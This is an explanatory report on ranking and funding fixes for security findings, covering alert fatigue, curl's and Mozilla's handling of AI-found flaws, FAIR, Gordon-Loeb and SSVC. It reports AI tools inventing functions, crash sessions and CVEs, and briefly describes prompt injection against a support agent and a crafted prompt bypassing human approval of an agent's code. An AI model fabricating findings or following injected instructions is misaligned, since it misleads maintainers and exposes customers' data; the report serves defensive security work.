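A false alarm reports a problem that doesn't exist, such as a warning that the retailer's agent can issue refunds when it can't. Other alarms are true but unimportant, such as a report of a flaw that lets customers crash only their own chat. A team can also have more real, serious findings than it can handle. If it has 200 and time for only 20, better detection won't help.

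Hospital studies often don't clearly distinguish false alarms from unimportant ones. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that between 86 and 99.5% of patient monitor alarms are false. But *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which 70.8% of intensive-care alarms were valid and only 15.3% were false. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, since a monitor can correctly detect a change that passes by itself. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less.

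*Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports that adult intensive care units have about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, and that over 80% of them need no action.

### Why a good scorer still raises mostly needless alarms

Suppose a scanner gives the retailer 1,000 findings, of which 20 are serious. A scorer flags 90% of the serious ones and, by mistake, 10% of the rest:

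serious findings flagged: 20 × 0.90 = 18

other findings flagged: 980 × 0.10 = 98

share of alarms that are serious: 18 ÷ (18 + 98) = about 16%

Only about one in six of the scorer's alarms is serious, even though it catches 90% of serious findings. Harmless findings trigger alarms at a much lower rate, but they are so much more numerous that they produce most of the alarms. Inferring from the 90% figure that most alarms are serious is an example of the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with formalising this problem for security alerts.

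| Case | Alarms | Serious alarms | Serious findings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scorer | 116 | 18 (16%) | 2 |
| Flags every serious finding | 118 | 20 (17%) | 0 |
| Wrongly flags 1% of the rest instead of 10% | 28 | 18 (64%) | 2 |
| Original scorer, 10,000 findings, still 20 serious | 1,016 | 18 (2%) | 2 |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth quadruples the share of alarms worth reading, while detecting every serious finding barely changes it. The last row shows how cheap AI scanning could affect a team if it turns up many more findings but few more serious ones.

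### Evidence from clinics

Some of the best figures on how people respond to frequent alerts come from primary care. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, their record system showed them about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug warnings.

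The researchers tested two explanations for alarm fatigue. If clinicians were overloaded, those with more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts would accept fewer alerts. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, a new reminder would work well at first and then lose its effect.

The results partly supported overload as an explanation. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time.

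Limited time may explain the 30% drop as much as lost trust does. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. If a fourth reminder lowers acceptance to 14%, the clinician still accepts 0.56 per visit, almost as many as before. But an unimportant reminder could take the place of an important one. The study was also observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

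Desensitisation happens in some settings. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But they also cite a review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the percentage that clinicians overrode.

A lack of complaints doesn't prove alarms are working. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant reported no fatigue because the alerts were too poor for anyone to rely on.

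### Evidence from tornado warnings

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, so they are a good test of whether people stop heeding warnings that are often wrong. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. When an area's false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and injuries 14 to 32% higher, with other factors held constant.

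Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found a different pattern when they surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with county records. In the average participant's county, about 87% of tornado warnings had been false, but participants estimated only 39%. Neither the actual false alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether participants reported taking shelter or other protective action. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report acting.

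Neither study settles the matter. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which are hard to misreport, but they didn't observe whether people ignored warnings. Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of what they had done. A laboratory study by LeClerc and Joslyn has been used on both sides of the debate. Insurance Journal covered it under the headline *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), while Lim and colleagues cite it as evidence against a false-alarm effect because lowering the false-alarm ratio made no significant difference to compliance.

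The claim that false alarms reliably teach people to ignore warnings is therefore too strong. But the surveys' weak result may not apply to security teams. The participants' counties averaged about 2.5 tornado warnings a year, whereas a security analyst may see hundreds of alerts in a day.

### Evidence from security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's network for attacks. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested how well simple rules could move alerts caused by attacks to the top of such a team's list. They used eight sets of alerts, one from a company's live network and the rest from test networks, all with simulated attacks.

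A ranking's score is the chance that it places a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Ranking by severity alone averaged 0.72, but was at best barely better than guessing on three of the eight sets. Ranking by five signals together averaged 0.92. The signals were severity, how many alerts a machine had raised in a short time, how varied those alerts were, how rare each type was, and whether that type recurred on a regular schedule. Ranking by variety alone averaged 0.87, probably because an attack with several steps tends to trigger several different rules.

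The average was as high as 0.92 partly because the scoring could use alerts that arrived after the one it was ranking. When it used only earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75, hardly better than ranking by severity alone. An analyst would have to wait for later alerts to get most of the benefit, and an attacker could use that time.

Uetz and colleagues measured how well the method ranks alerts. Their result shows that teams could review fewer false alerts, but they didn't measure whether analysts would be less tired or more attentive. They also collect reports from companies that use the method, including one where the share of alerts that were true rose from about 7% to 33%, but companies where it failed are less likely to have publicised their results.

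### curl: from fake reports to minor ones

curl is a free program for transferring data, and its code runs in an estimated 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk from October, describes how AI changed the security reports the project receives. One early AI report named a function that didn't exist and included a made-up debugging session for a crash that never happened. On 1 February 2026, the project ended its bug bounty, which had paid people for finding flaws.

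The reports then got much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) says that by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI. But good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. In the October talk, Stenberg says that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw.

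On 5 November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of Low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong report proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem. A year earlier, only about 15% of 809 findings from two other AI tools had done so, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. The tools differ, so the comparison is rough, but reports of real but unimportant problems had become a much bigger problem for curl than false alarms. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for a Low vulnerability, which moved some reports into the "ordinary bug" row.

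### Invented CVEs and 271 Firefox flaws

Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security firm JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The fake entries still reached the US government's official database, and one received the maximum severity score of 10. A severity score describes how bad a flaw would be if it were real, so a team that sorted its work by severity would have put that fake flaw at the top.

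Mozilla's engineers used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 security flaws in the Firefox browser and fixed them in Firefox 150. An earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that 180 of the 271 flaws were rated High in severity, 80 Moderate and 11 Low.

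Attackers usually need to chain a High-rated flaw with others to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of protection. Mozilla rates certain kinds of memory error as High because it assumes that someone could exploit them with enough effort, and it generally doesn't build a working attack to check. This approach lowers the risk of dismissing a dangerous flaw and leaves more time for finding and fixing others.

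Mozilla coped partly because its system filtered out speculative findings before they reached the engineers, by requiring the AI to produce a test case that triggered each flaw. Mozilla also had more than 100 people contributing code. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. A team that can fix everything has much less need to rank its findings, but few teams can assign that many people to the work.

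### Raising the threshold

A team with less capacity can flag fewer findings by requiring a higher score. Suppose a stricter threshold flags 70% of the retailer's 20 serious findings and 2% of the other 980. The team then gets about 34 alarms, 14 of them for serious findings, but misses six serious findings instead of two.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how many alarms the team can check. If it has time for all 116 alarms from the original scorer, the stricter threshold just leaves another four serious weaknesses open to attackers. If it has time for only 40, checking 40 of the 116 at random would find about six serious weaknesses, while checking the stricter list would find 14. A team with a reliable ranking can work down from the top until time runs out instead of using a fixed threshold.

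Other organisations don't have to follow one team's severity threshold. The curl maintainers considered dismissing all Low vulnerabilities, but another organisation could still issue the CVEs through the CVE Program's appeals process. Stenberg instead rejects more reports of problems that would never harm a real user. The risk is that an attacker exploits a combination of settings that the maintainers thought nobody would try.

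### Capping the share rated Critical

A cap limits the top band to a fixed share of findings, such as 5%. Scorers then have to compare findings with each other, and a product team can't label everything Critical to get attention. But there is little direct evidence that people respond better when the top band is small. Hospitals have tried tiered alerts, which reserve the most intrusive warnings for the worst dangers, but *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports only single-site evidence that they are feasible.

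A cap on High ratings can also hide a real emergency. If Mozilla had limited the rating to 5% of the 271 flaws, it would have had to downgrade 167 of the 180 it rated High, and its managers might not have seen why the work needed so many people. It is safer to limit how many findings the team works on at once and leave the ratings alone. Managers can then see how many serious findings are waiting.

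Mozilla keeps its top band, Critical, small by reserving it for flaws that are publicly known or that attackers are already using. It makes no technical distinction between Critical and High. More flaws can be rated Critical when attacks increase. The drawback is that a flaw may become Critical only after someone has been attacked, so the team still has to fix High flaws promptly.

### Checking old ratings

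A team can compare past ratings with what happened later. If the retailer's staff investigated 50 findings rated Critical and only five turned out to be serious, the threshold for Critical is probably too low. They can also do this for each source of reports. The curl maintainers confirmed five of the 45 vulnerabilities that scanner claimed, so they have good reason to trust its next batch of labels less, though not to ignore its reports.

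Findings that the team wrongly dismissed are much harder to discover. The original scorer left 884 findings unflagged, including two serious ones. If the retailer checked 50 of the 884 at random, it would have only an 11% chance of finding at least one of the serious ones. A sample with no serious findings is therefore weak reassurance, and whenever an incident happens, the team should also look up how the underlying risk was originally rated. The team can watch for fatigue more directly by counting the alerts on which nobody makes a decision.

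Exclusions, the rules that silence particular false alarms, need checking too. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that they accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An exclusion that silences alerts about a harmless backup job in March could hide an attacker who copies the same files in December, so each exclusion should have an expiry date.

### The work that comes before the score

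All of these remedies still require assessing each finding before scoring it. Stenberg's talk quotes an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000 before anyone fixed anything.

Teams can reduce the work by merging duplicate reports and requiring a test that reproduces the problem. But merging may hide a flaw if two similar reports describe different ones, and requiring a test may exclude real flaws that are hard to reproduce, especially prompt injections that work only some of the time.

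More people can also help assess vulnerabilities. Since 26 October, curl has asked reporters to post Low and Medium vulnerabilities publicly. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites anyone to challenge the ratings. Attackers can read the public reports too, which gives them a little longer to exploit each flaw before users receive the fix, so the project still handles High and Critical reports in private.

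Some people have told Stenberg to ignore all AI reports. On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanner to find and report a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a curl user's machine. The attack would be very difficult, but the flaw was curl's first High vulnerability since 2023. The maintainers brought their next release forward by two weeks to fix it, as Stenberg had announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

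The maintainers had stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July to recover from the workload. Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but didn't yet know whether it had given attackers an advantage. If Anthropic had found the High flaw on 1 July, it might have had to wait a month to report it.

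## From scores to spending decisions

Risk scores rank the problems, but to decide what to fund, the retailer also needs to know how much the fix for each finding would cost and how far it would lower the risk. The biggest risk may have no good fix, while a smaller one may cost almost nothing to fix.

### What a dollar removes

The retailer has $180,000 to spend and one possible fix for each finding. The prices of the fixes are invented, like the rest of the example. Each fix reduces the expected yearly loss by the drop in likelihood multiplied by the impact, which for Finding A is (0.15 − 0.03) × $2 million = $240,000.

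| Finding | Cost of fix | Likelihood before and after | Expected loss removed in a year | Removed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leak of customer records | $120,000 | 15% to 3% | $240,000 | $2.00 |
| B: embarrassing text | $60,000 | 90% to 30% | $12,000 | $0.20 |
| C: takeover of the build server | $20,000 | 1% to 0.2% | $120,000 | $6.00 |
| D: runaway usage bills | $5,000 | 40% to 4% | $18,000 | $3.60 |

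If the team buys fixes in order of matrix score, it buys those for A and B, which use the whole budget and remove $252,000 of expected loss a year. If it goes in order of the last column instead, it buys the fixes for C, D and A for $145,000 and removes $378,000 a year, which is 50% more for $35,000 less.

Ranking by expected loss would have picked the same three fixes, but partly by luck. Finding A would top that list even if the only available fix cost $120,000 and cut the likelihood from 15% to 14%, reducing expected loss by $20,000 a year.

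Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, used simulations to compare ways of choosing which fixes to fund. Simple formulas such as probability × impact sometimes achieved only 60% of the risk reduction possible with the same budget. Ranking fixes by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100%, except with the smallest budgets. The simulated conditions favoured the simple formulas, since the fixes didn't affect each other and the components of risk were independent.

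The exception for small budgets matters to a team with only four fixes. If the retailer had $140,000, ranking by return would buy C and D first and leave $115,000, slightly less than A costs. Adding B would bring the total expected loss removed to only $150,000, whereas buying A and C would use the full $140,000 and remove $360,000. With so few options, the team can compare all 16 combinations.

The table compares the price of each fix with one year of its benefit. Finding B's fix would pay for itself if it worked for five years, though few estimates about AI systems will stay accurate that long. The price should also include running costs, including the staff time spent on false alarms.

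Research on prioritisation often leaves out the cost of repairs. *Ties at the Top* (2026) compares CVSS with EPSS, which predicts exploitation, by using each to select the same number of CVEs to fix. It warns that the two sets may not cost the same to repair.

### When fixes overlap or estimates are wrong

Two fixes for the same finding can't both deliver their full benefit. Restricting the agent to 4,000 customer records would remove $270,000 of Finding A's $300,000 expected annual loss. If the budget lists that restriction and the $120,000 fix separately, they appear to remove $510,000 in total, which is more than the entire expected loss. Once the restriction is in place, the $120,000 fix removes only another $24,000 a year, so the retailer should probably not buy it.

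One upgrade may also close several findings, so *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) groups vulnerabilities by the action that would fix them, then ranks the actions by the risk they remove, or by risk removed per unit of cost where the cost is known.

Fixes can also fail together. Cox (2009) shows in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* that working down a priority list doesn't give the greatest benefit when the risk reductions are uncertain and correlated. If the retailer relied on one vendor's scanner to protect both the agent and the build server, a flaw in the scanner would expose it to both ruinous losses. Using two vendors might give the same average reduction, but a company with $5 million in the bank has good reason to prefer it.

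The least certain input is the likelihood of Finding C, which could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. C drops below D in the ranking if its likelihood is under 0.6%, and below A if it is under 0.33%. Under 0.17%, the fix costs more than it saves in a year. These thresholds assume that the fix removes four-fifths of the likelihood, whatever its starting value.

With $180,000, the team can afford all three fixes, so their order doesn't matter unless C's fix stops being worth buying. With $125,000, it could buy D and either A or C, and C would be the better choice only if C's likelihood were above 2%. The team should therefore check the build server's installation rules before spending the money.

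Costs are uncertain too. In the simulations in *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments* (2017), packages priced close to the budget limit were more likely to exceed it. Choosing A and B carries this risk because it leaves the retailer no money for overruns. At larger budgets, uncertainty made little difference to the average damage in those simulations.

### FAIR: ranges and simulation

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a popular method of estimating losses in money. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss, and splits each into parts. The retailer's figures for Finding A fit the model well.

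| Part of the model | What it means | Finding A |
|---|---|---|
| Threat event frequency | How often somebody attacks | 30% chance in a year |
| Susceptibility | Chance that an attack does harm | 50% |
| Primary loss | Direct cost of the event | $1 million |
| Secondary loss event frequency | Share of events that bring fines, lawsuits or other fallout | 10% |
| Secondary loss magnitude | Cost of that fallout | $10 million |

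A computer can use these numbers to simulate 10,000 years. In about 8,500 of them there is no leak, in 1,350 the retailer loses $1 million, and in 150 it loses $11 million. The average loss is $300,000 a year, as before. With the fix, the $11 million loss happens in about 30 years.

Most FAIR users would enter ranges. For example, the chance of being targeted might be between 10% and 50%, and the attacker's chance of success between 25% and 75%, which puts the yearly likelihood between 2.5% and 37.5%. The $120,000 fix removes four-fifths of the expected loss, so it pays for itself within a year if the likelihood is above 7.5%. If every value in each range is equally plausible and the two chances are independent, the fix pays for itself within a year in about 84% of simulated cases, a result that is more useful to a manager than a score of 12.

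Simulation also shows how each package affects the worst outcomes. The retailer has about a 2.5% chance a year of a loss that would bankrupt it. Fixing A and B lowers that to 1.3%, while fixing C, D and A lowers it to 0.5%.

FAIR assumes that people can give sensible ranges, which critics doubt. *Modelling cyber risk*, an article on the use of FAIR in banks, quotes JP Morgan's security chief, Rohan Amin, who calls estimates of a bank's loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess". A likelihood and impact score, such as 12, rests on the same guess, so the objection applies equally to it.

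In *A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, Wang, Neil and Fenton found that FAIR's calculations relied on triangular distributions, which need only a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value. These distributions are a poor fit for long-tailed losses, where most losses are small and a few are enormous. Their own version was more accurate for such losses and gave similar results in ordinary cases. The FAIR Institute's current standard doesn't require any particular distribution, so this is a fault in some software rather than in the model. Wang and colleagues also think FAIR treats attackers too simply. For example, if the retailer protects its agent, an attacker may go after the build server instead, which would raise the likelihood of Finding C.

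### Gordon-Loeb: how much to spend in total

FAIR estimates a loss but doesn't say how much protection is enough. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model for that question in 2002. In their notation, v is the current probability of a breach, L is the loss it would cause, z is the extra spending on security, and S(z, v) is the probability of a breach after that spending:

net benefit = (v − S(z, v)) × L − z

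A company should keep spending until the next dollar removes only one dollar of expected loss. The model assumes that each extra dollar reduces the probability of a breach by less than the one before. For two broad families of curves that behave this way, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

Finding A's expected loss is $300,000, so the rule limits spending on it to about $110,000. The fix costs $120,000 but is still clearly worth buying. The conflict would disappear if the retailer could buy slightly less protection. If each extra dollar cut the remaining likelihood by the same proportion, as in one of Gordon and Loeb's curves, the best amount to spend would be about $104,000. That would cut the likelihood to 3.7% instead of 3%, and the net benefit would be only about $1,600 higher than with the full fix. In practice, the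 retailer has to buy the whole fix or none of it.

The rule also doesn't determine which fixes to buy. The four findings have a total expected loss of $488,000, and 37% of that is about $180,000, which is the retailer's budget. A manager could spend the whole budget on A and B and still comply.

Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, proved that the best amount to spend can exceed the 37% limit and approach 50% of the expected loss, even within the model's own assumptions. If a company could remove Finding A entirely for $300,000, and the returns diminished in a particular way, it would do best to spend almost $150,000 and remove about three-quarters of the risk. By relaxing one mathematical condition, Willemson raised the figure to nearly 100%.

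Willemson's more damaging objection is that there is no reason to think the curves Gordon and Loeb chose describe how security spending works in any real company. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, accepts that the 37% rule doesn't always hold and that companies can estimate the inputs only imprecisely, but argues that systematic estimates are still better than improvised ones. That is a reasonable defence of the general principle of comparing the next dollar spent with the loss it removes, but a weak defence of the 37% figure.

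The guide also covers harm to outsiders. A company that counts only its own losses will spend less on security than is best for society. If a leak from the retailer also caused customers $2 million of harm, the fix for Finding A would remove twice as much harm per dollar, but the retailer's accounts would show only half of that reduction.

The original model covers a single spending decision for one period, but attacks come in bursts. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, simulated a company that raises its spending after each attack. Its net benefit was up to 15% higher than with the best constant rate of spending. Most of that gain came from varying the spending over time. Reacting to each attack added less than 1% compared with a plan that varied spending on a fixed schedule based on the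 correct average attack rate.

### SSVC: a decision in place of a score

In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a team answers a few questions about a vulnerability and follows a decision tree to an action rather than a numerical score. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* gives an example tree for organisations that run software, with four possible outcomes. "Defer" means do nothing for now, and "scheduled" means make the fix during regular maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means act at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary, and "immediate" means put all resources into the fix, even if normal operations have to stop.

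Running Finding A through the tree takes four answers:

- **Exploitation:** Attackers have a well-known method, since instructions for prompt injection are public, but the retailer has no reliable evidence of attacks on agents like its own. The answer is "public proof of concept".
- **Exposure:** Anyone on the internet can write to the support desk, so the answer is "open".
- **Automatable:** An attacker can write a program that finds such agents and sends them hundreds of messages. The answer is "yes", although a colleague could object that an injection that works once in a hundred tries isn't reliable.
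- **Human impact:** This combines harm to people with harm to the organisation's essential work. The leak would do some harm to customers and would disrupt the business without stopping it, so the answer is "medium".

The outcome is "scheduled". The next table shows how it would change with other answers.

| Human impact | Not automatable | Automatable | Automatable, and attacks under way |
|---|---|---|---|
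| Low | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Medium | Scheduled | Scheduled (Finding A) | Out-of-cycle |
| High | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Very high | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |

A colleague who considers that a violent former partner could learn a customer's address might rate the impact "high", which would move Finding A to "out-of-cycle". The two colleagues can at least see which answer they disagree on. If criminals started attacking support agents in this way, the outcome would change without anyone recalculating a score.

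SSVC relies on the assumption that a few coarse answers are enough to choose an action. It avoids multiplying ordinal ratings but still produces ties. Of the 72 combinations of answers in this tree, 42 lead to "scheduled" and only three, all with attacks already under way, lead to "immediate", though real findings won't be spread evenly over the combinations. The tree doesn't rank findings within a category, and the outcome of every branch is somebody's judgement.

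The tree also doesn't account for the cost of a fix. Finding A would be "scheduled" whether its fix cost $1,200 or $1.2 million. SSVC can therefore help a team decide when to act, but not how to divide $180,000. It works best for patches, where the fix exists and the main drawback is the disruption of installing it. No patch stops a model from following hidden instructions. For such cases, CERT/CC advises either accepting the risk or reducing it in other ways, such as by shutting down a service.

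CISA publishes some of the answers for vulnerabilities with a CVE number. Its version of the tree has five questions, and it publishes answers to three of them, according to *SSVC.pm* (2026), a developer's guide to software for using the tree. Each organisation has to judge the other two itself, because they concern its mission and the public's well-being. Some prompt-injection flaws in widely used products now have records with these published answers. GCVE, a vulnerability database, lists one from August 2026 in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, in which a crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person approves the agent's code. Its SSVC entry recorded no known exploitation.

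An AI-specific version of SSVC is less convincing. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization* pairs each vulnerability with the AIVSS risk factors it affects, then sorts the pairs first by whether the team has confirmed that the factor is present and second by CVSS severity. A Medium flaw in an agent the team has examined therefore ranks above a Critical flaw in one it has not. This may be a sensible order for repairs, but a team that followed it strictly could leave its worst agent unexamined.

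### Deadlines, release gates and accepted risk

Organisations often attach rules to scores so that a rating leads to action. The simplest rule is a repair deadline, such as 7 days for Critical and 30 for High. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* notes that many organisations already have four levels of expected response time, which match SSVC's four outcomes. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* explains that the most urgent outcome in its decision tree, "Act", also involves the organisation's leaders.

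The retailer can base its deadlines on what a delay costs. Each month without the fix for Finding A costs $20,000 in avoidable expected loss. The figure is $10,000 for C, $1,500 for D and $1,000 for B. A and C deserve the tighter deadlines, although the matrix ranks C last.

A release gate is a rule that a product can't launch while it has an open finding above some threshold. Gates give a security team influence before launch, when problems are usually cheapest to fix. But a gate can cost more than the losses it prevents. If the support agent hadn't launched yet, delaying it until Finding A was fixed would avoid about $5,800 of expected loss a week. If the agent would save the retailer $50,000 a week in staff costs, the delay would cost far more than it saved. A sharp threshold also gives people a reason to understate a risk that scores just above it. The retailer could let a senior manager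 override the gate if the manager gives a written reason.

Such an override is one form of risk acceptance, in which a named person agrees to leave a risk in place. After buying the fixes for C, D and A, the retailer still has an expected loss of $110,000 a year: $60,000 from A, $30,000 from C, $18,000 from B and $2,000 from D. The head of customer support could reasonably accept the risk of embarrassing text. Finding C still has a 0.2% annual chance of bankrupting the company, so the board should decide whether to accept it, even though its expected loss is only half of A's.

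A signature is useful only if the form records what the person accepted. The form should state the likelihood, the impact, the defences assumed to be in place and an expiry date. If the retailer later lets its agent issue refunds, the old acceptance should lapse because it didn't cover that risk.

### Do organisations with shared scores lose less?

There is very little evidence that risk scores improve spending decisions. No published field study appears to have compared the losses of organisations that use shared risk scores with those of similar organisations that don't. In 2008, Cox noted that little research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices improve decisions. *Towards Approaches to Continuous Assessment of Cyber Risk* (2015) found little documented evidence that the scores then in use were correlated with the risks that systems faced. Researchers have since tested EPSS against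 real exploitation, but those tests don't measure losses.

The evidence for the newer methods is hardly better. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which developed SSVC with CISA, listed further testing of its decision trees as future work. FAIR has accounts from satisfied users. In ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom*, the Swiss telecoms company's security team explains that it distrusted its coloured risk chart partly because nobody could say what "red" or "high" meant. That is a good reason to switch, but one company's account of its choice can't show that its losses fell.

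Even the more basic claim that security spending prevents incidents was hard to establish. Gandal, Moore and colleagues knew of no earlier econometric evidence for it when they wrote *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. In raw data, companies that take more precautions often have more incidents, because many companies invest only after an attack. Woods and Böhme likewise warn in *SoK* that simple statistics can produce spurious results about security and harm.

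Gandal, Moore, Riordan and Barnir dealt with this by using a survey of Israeli companies that included questions about a cybersecurity directive. The directive gave them an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects a company's chance of an incident only by changing how many precautions it takes. This let them estimate the effect of precautions that weren't just a response to an attack. They found robust evidence that precautions make incidents less likely. Their result supports spending on security, but it doesn't show that companies choose better precautions when they use scores.

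Public policy has the same gap. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) says cyber policymaking relies heavily on intuition, anecdote and incomplete data, and recommends measuring the harm incidents cause instead of counting vulnerabilities. Even with better records, it is hard to separate the effect of a security measure from the effect of changes in the attackers. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) points out that reductions in risk are harder to attribute to a cause than gains in productivity, particularly while threats are changing.

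A proper trial would have to be large. Suppose 15% of companies have a serious incident each year and shared scoring cuts this to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need to assign about 700 companies to use the scores and another 700 to carry on as before, then follow them all for a year.

Testing how a shared score affects spending decisions would be much cheaper. Researchers could give several dozen security teams the same findings, prices and budget, have half the teams use a shared score, and compare how much expected loss each team's choices remove. On the retailer's list, a team that bought as many fixes as it could afford might remove as little as $150,000 of expected loss (B, C and D) or as much as $378,000 (C, D and A), depending only on the order it bought them in.
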